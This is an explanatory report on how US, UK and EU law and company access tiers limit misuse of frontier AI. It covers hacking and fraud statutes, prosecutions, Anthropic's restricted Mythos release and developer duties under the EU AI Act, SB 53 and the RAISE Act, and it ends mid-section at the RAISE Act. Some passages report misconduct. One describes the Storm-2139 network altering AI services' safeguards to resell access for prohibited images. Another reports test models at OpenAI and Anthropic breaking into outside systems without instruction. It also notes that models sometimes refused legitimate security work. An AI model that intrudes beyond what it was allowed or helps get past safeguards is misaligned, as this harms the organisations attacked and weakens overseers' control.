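# Legal and regulatory limits on misuse of the most capable AI systems, and how well access tiers enforce them

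## What the claim says, and the kinds of rule it relies on

Limits on the misuse of AI are the laws, government orders and company policies that determine what people may do with AI systems and who may use the strongest ones. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm or break the law, such as by cloning a voice to defraud someone's parents or using a model to find a way into a hospital's network. It does not include accidents or damage that a system causes without anyone asking for it. These limits matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI build several of them.

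In arguments over new AI legislation, a common reply is that the necessary limits already exist. The reply makes two claims:

1. Harmful uses of AI are already illegal, because the law forbids fraud, hacking and the like whatever tool the offender picks.
2. Companies and governments already keep the most dangerous capabilities away from people who should not have them.

Either could be true without the other, and they work differently. A criminal law carries the threat of punishment but leaves the act possible, while a restriction on access is meant to make the act harder, even for people no court will ever reach.

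The claim about law has wide support. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an October 2026 essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, writes that "There is no AI exemption." Chisholm argues that wire-fraud and identity-theft statutes cover voice cloning and that negligence law covers the companies that build or deploy AI, citing a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal found Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. Someone who hurts a person with a hammer is responsible for the injury, and no legislature writes a separate legal code for making hammers. Both pieces are advocacy against new rules for developers, and Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

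But critics of the industry also want existing law enforced. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and antitrust agency), called in September 2026 for existing law to be used against dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). State attorneys general are already applying privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents, according to Miller's report from a policy conference, *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* (2026). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer that takes no side on particular policies, lists hacking, defamation and malpractice among the harms that existing law covers.

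So the main disagreement is over whether prohibition is enough, since few people dispute what the law forbids. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a user's liability begins only after the harm has occurred, and that offenders can hide behind anonymous accounts and foreign servers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, grant that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are illegal whether or not AI is involved. They still propose preventive regulation of the largest developers, because frontier systems may come to enable large-scale cyberattacks or biological weapons. Even Chisholm leaves room for a rule that applies before anyone is hurt, provided lawmakers name the danger and show why current law falls short. Whether prohibition is enough depends mainly on how much of the danger comes from harms that happen too fast,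 or do too much permanent damage, for punishment afterwards to be adequate.

### Why restricted access became central in 2026

The claim about access is newer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers could use the same skill. Anthropic instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defence, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this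 a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified.

OpenAI took a less restrictive approach that month. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that the company planned to open a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users and expand its access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed verification. By June the two companies' strategies had begun to converge. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards (measures that stop a model from helping with prohibited tasks) and reserved Mythos 5 for approved users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's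 kingmakers* described the shared approach as selective access and noted that it also lets both companies make money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone.

### How people reach a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, so control over it depends almost entirely on where the file is stored.

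Most people type into an app or website, and the provider's computers return an answer. Businesses more often use a programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers automatically. Customers can also rent a model through a cloud platform, alongside the storage and servers they already buy there. Approved users could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API and through the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that Amazon listed it on the day of the launch. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters users can download and run without the developer's involvement.

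When people use a model through an app, an API or a cloud platform, the weights stay on machines that the provider or its cloud partner operates. The provider can therefore require an account and close it. It can also run a classifier, a separate automated check that labels requests or answers as allowed or prohibited, and block or redirect whatever the classifier flags. For example, Fable 5 at launch passed some high-risk questions on cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list further powers of a developer that hosts its own model, such as limiting how fast a customer can send requests, updating the safeguards after release, investigating abuse and withdrawing the model.

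Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of those powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain it, remove its safeguards, connect it to other software and pass it on, and the developer may never find out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also places the loss of control at publication.

Hosting a model gives a provider the means to control its use but doesn't guarantee that control. A company that builds a product on an API sits between the developer and the end user, and a cloud platform adds another business to the chain. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) treats the developer, the company that serves the model, the end user and anyone who retrains it as separate possible adversaries, since each can defeat different controls. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules while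 a model is in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially, but they are ready only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The ratings also exclude models that people run on their own hardware. The claim about access therefore applies at best to hosted models, and its value depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the most capable ones.

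### Dual use

Many of the abilities that worry governments are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is the clearest case. Mythos Preview discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic reported it and the maintainers fixed it. An attacker who found it first would have searched in the same way but kept it secret. In biology, Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a model that can discuss virology in detail, which might help one person develop a weapon or another develop a vaccine sooner, "depending on who is using it and why."

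Suppose two people give a model the code behind a bank's login page and ask it to find a weakness and prove that it is real. One works for a security firm the bank has hired, and the other intends to steal from the bank's customers. Their requests may match word for word. The legal difference between them lies in the bank's permission and the person's intent, but neither appears in the text the model receives, and either person could type "I have authorisation".

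The developer can refuse both the tester and the thief, help both, or try to establish who is asking. Refusing both can block legitimate work. Some of OpenAI's security partners found that earlier GPT models sometimes would not answer dual-use questions, and Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work at launch. Helping both gives the thief the same help as the tester. Establishing who is asking leads to identity verification, which checks that an account belongs to a real, named person or organisation, and to access tiers, which set the models a user may reach and the safeguards the provider relaxes. For a few kinds of request, the developer doesn't need to know who is asking. Nobody has a good reason to generate child sexual abuse material, for example, so a developer can block it for every user.

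### Three kinds of rule, and four questions to ask of each

When someone says that "existing rules" cover a danger, they may mean one of three kinds of rule. The first is a law that binds the user, such as a statute against hacking. The second is a law that binds the developer, for example by requiring safety tests or reports before any misuse occurs. The third is a restriction on who can use a model at all.

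Duties on developers are easily confused with restrictions on access. Toh and Jain observe that regulation and the companies' own safety frameworks mostly set out what a developer must do as its models grow more capable, and contain few rules about who may then obtain the capability. A developer could complete every required test and still sell the model to anyone.

Either a company or a government can restrict access. Project Glasswing was Anthropic's own decision, made while it was in discussions with US officials. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) records another decision of its own in June, to add about 150 partners to the existing 50 or so. Ten days after that announcement, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not check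 every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

A company's restriction is a policy that the company can change, and the same is true of most promises companies make to governments. In September 2026, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that would have been binding (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

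Four questions help to establish what any of these rules is worth:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What triggers it?
3. Who checks?
4. What follows a breach?

Even a strict rule can end up applying to nothing if its trigger is badly chosen. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough stand-in for dangerous capability. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger based on the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. The European Union's AI Act still uses training computation, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic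 risk.

Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish facts that outsiders can verify, such as whether a developer submitted a model for review, from facts that stay inside the company, such as whether its safety practices match its public commitments. They also cite research on crime that found the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity.

Put to the kinds of rule above, with government and company restrictions on separate lines, the questions get roughly these answers:

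| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on the user | The person who commits the act | Usually the harmful or unauthorised act | Police, prosecutors, victims who sue | Prison, fines, damages |
| Law on the developer | The company that builds the model | A threshold, such as training computation or company size | A regulator or attorney general | Fines, damages, court orders |
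| Government restriction on access | The company that supplies the model | Supplying a named model to a person outside the permitted group | The agency that issued the order | Penalties under the law behind the order |
| Company restriction on access | Customers, through their contracts | A request for a restricted model or task | The company itself | Loss of access |

The claim about access relies mostly on the bottom row, the only one in which a single firm writes the rule, judges compliance and earns revenue from the customers it admits. That arrangement may still work well, because Anthropic and OpenAI know more about their models than any regulator does and can close an account far faster than a prosecutor can bring a case. But an outsider can do little to confirm that the company applied its own rule, and a person it turns away loses access only to that company's model.

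## Laws that punish the person who misuses AI

The main US laws against hacking, fraud and biological weapons define a crime by what a person did and what that person knew or intended, and none of them mentions AI. The first four discussed here are sections of title 18, the part of the United States Code that contains most federal crimes, and lawyers refer to them by number.

### What a prosecutor must prove

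Section 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is the main federal hacking law. Its core offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. Other parts cover damaging computers, trafficking in passwords and extortion. Federal prosecutors follow a charging policy in the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, last updated in May 2022. They must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, which they might do with a written warning or the defendant's own messages. They should decline a case if the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. It is therefore much easier to tell the bank's hired tester from the thief in court than in a chat, because a prosecutor can produce evidence such as the tester's contract or the thief's private messages.

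Section 1030 also covers attempts, but asking a model to find a flaw is not normally an attempt to break into a computer. Someone who obtains working attack code and never uses it has usually committed no offence under this section.

Wire fraud (section 1343) requires a scheme to obtain money or property through lies that matter to the victim's decision, an intent to defraud, and an electronic communication that crosses a state or national border. If a caller uses a clone of a chief executive's voice, the cloned voice is part of the lie. The scheme doesn't have to succeed. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank.

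Section 1028 covers fake identity documents and the use of another person's identifying details to commit a crime. A companion section on aggravated identity theft adds a mandatory two years in prison when the theft accompanies certain other felonies. Prosecutors often bring these charges together. The Justice Department announced that a Canadian who hacked a US cloud storage provider and extorted its customers had pleaded guilty to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and a related conspiracy. That case didn't involve AI, but the same charges would apply to someone who used AI to commit those crimes.

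Section 175 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and the maximum sentence is life. A lesser offence, with a ten-year maximum, is knowingly having an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove a planned attack for this lesser offence. Neither offence covers asking questions about pathogens. A chat with a model could later help to prove intent, but a prosecutor can't charge an attempt until someone takes a substantial step towards making or getting the weapon.

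### Sexual images

Congress created a new crime to cover one kind of AI misuse, fake intimate images. Before 2025, no federal criminal statute squarely covered a realistic fake nude of an adult. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, forbids knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. This includes "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. If the victim is an adult, the prosecutor must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children.

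The Act punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making a fake of an adult and keeping it private. Federal law is stricter about children, and an older statute covers producing obscene images of child abuse even if no real child appears in them.

The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to take down an image within 48 hours of a valid report, and they had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure or face enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as crypto.news reported. Removal helps a victim even if nobody finds out who posted the image, although other people may have copied it by then.

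### Who enforces these laws, and how the UK and EU compare

The Justice Department prosecutes the federal crimes, usually after an FBI investigation. The FTC can act against businesses for unfair or deceptive practices and for ignoring takedown requests, but it can't put anyone in prison. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, and they or local prosecutors bring charges under state criminal laws.

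The UK and the EU prohibit much the same conduct:

| Conduct | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Section 1030 | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | National laws that follow a 2013 directive |
| Fraud by impersonation | Sections 1343 and 1028 | Fraud Act 2006 | National criminal codes |
| Biological weapons | Section 175 | Biological Weapons Act 1974 | National laws under the 1972 weapons convention |
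| Fake sexual images of adults | Take It Down Act | Sexual Offences Act 2003, with later amendments | A 2024 directive, due in national law by June 2027 |
| Who prosecutes | Justice Department, state and local prosecutors | Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales | National prosecutors |
| Who supervises platforms | FTC | Ofcom, the communications regulator | National regulators and the European Commission |

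The main difference is how early the law applies. In the UK, it is a crime to make or obtain a program intending to use it for hacking, so someone who has a model write malware for that purpose could be guilty before attacking anyone. The EU's 2013 directive has a similar rule about hacking tools. Parliament also went further than Congress on sexual images, with a 2025 act that made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. These offences allow the police to step in sooner, if they know what a suspect is doing on their computer.

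### Section 4 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of it concerns the government's own cyber defences and its early access to frontier models, but Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing sections 1028, 1030, 1343 and all other applicable federal criminal laws against people who use AI to break into or damage a computer, and people who use AI during a break-in to further another crime. The section specifically includes the use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own.

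The section creates no new offence, because only Congress can define a federal crime, and it doesn't lengthen any criminal sentence. The order gives victims no right to sue if the Justice Department does nothing. Most of the order's other tasks had deadlines of 30 or 60 days, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this one as ongoing, with no due date.

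The section is also narrower than "AI crime" in general, because everything it describes involves illegal access to a computer or damage to one. It doesn't cover fraud by cloned voice with no break-in, or work on a biological weapon. The Attorney General can prosecute both anyway, so the section mainly affects which cases investigators spend time on. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden told clients that the department is likely to bring cases in this area.

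### Three prosecutions

On 7 April 2026 James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. Prosecutors believe this was the first conviction under the Take It Down Act. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes a campaign against at least six women. Strahler sent a fake sexual video of one of them to her co-workers and demanded nude photos from victims' mothers. Investigators counted more than 700 images he had created and posted to a child abuse website, and his phone held another 2,400 flagged images and videos. The judge had not scheduled sentencing when The Washington Times (2026) reported the plea.

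Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on that phone. If one company had noticed the abuse and closed his account, he would still have had plenty of others to use.

In a larger case that is still unproven, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges in November 2026 against three men over a scheme that allegedly took at least $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. According to Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, the men used AI to imitate the voices and faces of chief executives and outside lawyers, and persuaded accounting staff to wire large payments. One Missouri hospital system lost $4.8 million. The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and related conspiracies, all of which long predate deepfakes. Police arrested two of the men in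 Spain and the third in the UK. Lawyers for one of them say he had no involvement.

In the third case, evidence of the crime came from an AI tool. Prosecutors accused two brothers from Virginia, both federal contractors, of attacking government databases. Muneeb Akhter allegedly deleted about 96 databases. A minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear system logs, according to Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025). In May 2026 a jury convicted his brother, Sohaib, of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing a firearm, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*.

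These cases support the claim that existing law covers misuse, at least for fraud, hacking and (since 2025) fake images. They provide much less evidence about frontier models, because generating images, cloning voices and answering a question about logs don't require the most capable systems.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Victims of hacking can also sue under section 1030, without waiting for a prosecutor and with a lower burden of proof. Microsoft did so in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, against ten people it couldn't yet name who belonged to a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members used customers' login credentials exposed online to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would do and resold the access,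 with instructions for making prohibited content. Buyers produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Besides section 1030, it included claims under copyright, trademark and racketeering statutes and two under Virginia law. Three of the unnamed users had apparently made nothing that violated Microsoft's terms. Microsoft sued them anyway, because using stolen credentials to gain access was unlawful whatever they did next.

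The suit produced results quickly. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the operation depended on, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft called this a powerful deterrent, but the evidence is thin because it comes from the company that brought the suit and covers only the first weeks. Punishing the people involved is harder. Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals in the US and abroad, and dropped its claims against a suspect in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible prosecution. Of the four places where the named defendants appeared to live, only the UK has a working extradition treaty with the United States.

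A civil court can rule against defendants who never appear. In an earlier Microsoft suit against two unidentified hackers, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2021) granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction. Such orders can help a company take over websites and servers, but they are unlikely to make an anonymous defendant overseas pay anything.

### Whether breaking the terms of use is illegal

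The members of Storm-2139 gained access through other people's accounts. Many people who misuse AI will have their own accounts and will have accepted terms that forbid, for example, writing malware. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract but not generally a crime in itself. The provider can close the account and may be able to sue.

The Supreme Court moved the law in this direction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that he did not "exceed authorized access" under section 1030, even though he broke his department's rules. Ahn and Contarino (2022), in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA*, connect that ruling to the charging policy, which now bars prosecuting someone solely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public, for example by using a pseudonym on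 a site that prohibits them.

Prosecutors may still charge someone who gets into another person's account, or who continues using a system after its owner has clearly withdrawn permission in writing. A banned user who returns under a new name therefore takes a larger risk than someone who breaks the rules for the first time. A breach of contract can also coincide with a separate crime. Generating child abuse material is illegal whatever the provider's terms say, and an applicant who passes an identity check with a forged passport may violate section 1028.

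The Justice Department's policy is harder to apply to access tiers. It excludes terms-of-service cases for services that register people "without human intervention". A restricted model whose users need approval from staff may fall outside that exclusion, and if software keeps other customers out, bypassing that software looks like ordinary hacking. Under the policy, prosecutors must prove more than the later misuse of a service that the defendant was allowed to obtain. On that reading, an approved user who gets the model legitimately and then uses it to plan a theft has committed no crime against the AI company, though the theft itself would still be a crime. A court might read the statute differently, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

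### When an agent does the breaking in

Perplexity, an AI company, offers an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under section 1030. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out a preliminary order against Perplexity. The court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case two weeks after the ruling.

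If the reasoning holds, criminals will find it harder to blame the software. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) makes this point in its headline, which warns users that they might violate hacking law even though their AI agent can't.

These laws are weakest when it is unclear whether the person intended the crime. Someone who tells an agent to break into a company plainly intends a break-in, but someone who gives it a goal without foreseeing that it will hack somebody on the way may not. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems although no human had told them to. According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said that he would not look to section 1030 for those incidents as the law stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology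 lawyer, disagreed, arguing that after several such incidents a company can hardly claim not to know what its agents might do. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the statute to the operators of AI agents.

The incidents at the companies were accidents, so they don't count as misuse. But a deliberate offender could word an instruction vaguely and later claim that the agent chose the illegal method. Prosecutors would then need other evidence of intent, such as earlier messages or what the person did with the stolen data.

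### Whether punishment afterwards is enough

Their coverage is a strong reason to rely on these laws, and they will apply just as well to future tools. Police, courts and prosecutors already exist, so this approach needs no new regulator, and it places no burden on lawful AI users. Congress dealt with the clearest gap, fake sexual images of adults, with one act.

But the process is slow. In the $129 million case, almost two years passed between the first alleged fraud and the first arrest. The law was in force throughout, but if the charges are true, it didn't stop the scheme. The theft of medical records, or the circulation of a sexual image among someone's colleagues, is much harder to undo than the theft of money, which a company can sometimes recover.

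Prosecutors also need a defendant they can identify and bring to court. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. It announced no arrests and named no suspects (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Investigations take time, so two months without a public arrest is only weak evidence that the hackers can't be caught. Still, some of those responsible for such attacks probably live where American police can't reach them. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools for exploiting software flaws. The United States has no extradition treaty with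 Russia or China.

Living abroad doesn't always protect an offender. The Justice Department's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026) describes the case of a man who conspired to hack at least a dozen companies and steal more than $11.6 million in virtual currency. But the risk of punishment depends heavily on where the offender lives, and it is lowest in some of the countries whose attackers governments worry about most.

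That uncertainty weakens deterrence, and even being caught doesn't always stop an offender. Strahler went on making AI nudes after an arrest, according to Ars Technica's *First man convicted under Take It Down Act kept making AI nudes* (2026). His case doesn't show how many other people the Act has discouraged, which is hard to measure.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for relying on punishment. Section 175 already carries a life sentence, so Congress can do little to increase the penalty, and someone prepared to die in an attack may not care about prison. No court could compensate the victims of an epidemic. Prosecutors would have to act at the stage of attempt or conspiracy, so somebody would have to notice the plan in time. That might be an acquaintance, an AI company that refers a user to the police, or a DNA supplier that checks its customers' orders.

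## What the law requires of the companies that build the models

Criminal law mostly applies once someone attempts or commits a crime, but laws on developers can apply earlier, while a company is still testing a model or preparing to sell it. The main ones for frontier models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027. All three make the largest developers assess how their models could contribute to a catastrophe and report serious incidents to the government. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, although it mostly lets them decide how. None of the three expressly requires a developer to check who its users are.

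### The EU's ban on fake sexual images

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU. Most of them, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or scraping photographs to build facial recognition databases, have little to do with misuse of frontier models. In July 2026, however, the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus, which added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person who has not consented. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

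Almost any good image generator could produce such pictures, but the ban depends on a system's purpose and safeguards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a company may not supply a system whose purpose is to make them. It also may not supply a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes, unless it has adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people report. A developer whose chatbot will undress a stranger in a photograph on request must therefore block the request or stop offering the chatbot in the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

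This is the clearest duty to restrict a capability in any of the three laws. Article 5 contains nothing similar for hacking tools or biological weapons. Enforcement may also be slow at first, because it depends partly on national authorities. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which office was their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

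### The EU's duties for the most capable models

For most other dangers, the Act relies on the idea of systemic risk. The definition, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that a highly capable model could spread on a large scale. A developer whose model passes the threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 training operations, must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception.

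The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its capabilities. A small model with unusual abilities can therefore still come under the rules, which partly solves the problem that o1-mini posed for SB 1047.

Some duties apply to every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These have little effect on misuse. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, whose developers must:

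- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from the way people use the model;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The duty to mitigate matters most for misuse. A developer that learned its model could help an amateur produce a pathogen would have to reduce that risk as well as document it. But Article 55 doesn't mention refusals, classifiers, identity checks or limits on who may buy the model. The developer chooses the measures, and the Commission can judge whether they are adequate.

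The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Its safety and security chapter asks companies to set out in advance which risks they would consider unacceptable, and to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The risks they must examine include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The chapter gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering requests and answers or limiting access to vetted users, but a company can choose others.

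Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus left them generally unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before launching a model.

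*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

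Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So after four months, the Commission had announced no formal investigation of either company and no fines.

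Part of the dispute is whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. The exemption matters less for misuse by customers, because a model that customers can buy is on the market and no longer just a research project.

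The Commission's capacity is another limit. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, Gao reports.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls large frontier developers.

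A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it protects its model weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a reason, within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Smaller developers above the computing threshold don't need a framework, but they must publish a shorter transparency report when they release a new model.

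The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The alleged $129 million deepfake fraud would fall far below those thresholds, as would most attacks on a single hospital or bank. A company's framework could therefore meet the law's requirements and do nothing about ordinary fraud.

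Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. Legislators narrowed this duty before they passed the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, some kinds of incident now count only if they result in harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the state may not learn of a theft in time to prevent an attack.

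California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists the violations: failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, or failing to follow the company's own framework. Employees who face retaliation for raising concerns can also sue, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* explains.

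SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, so compliance can depend on the framework's wording, and the company has a reason to write it loosely. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

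### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. These amendments made the act similar to SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk writes that large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a safety framework.

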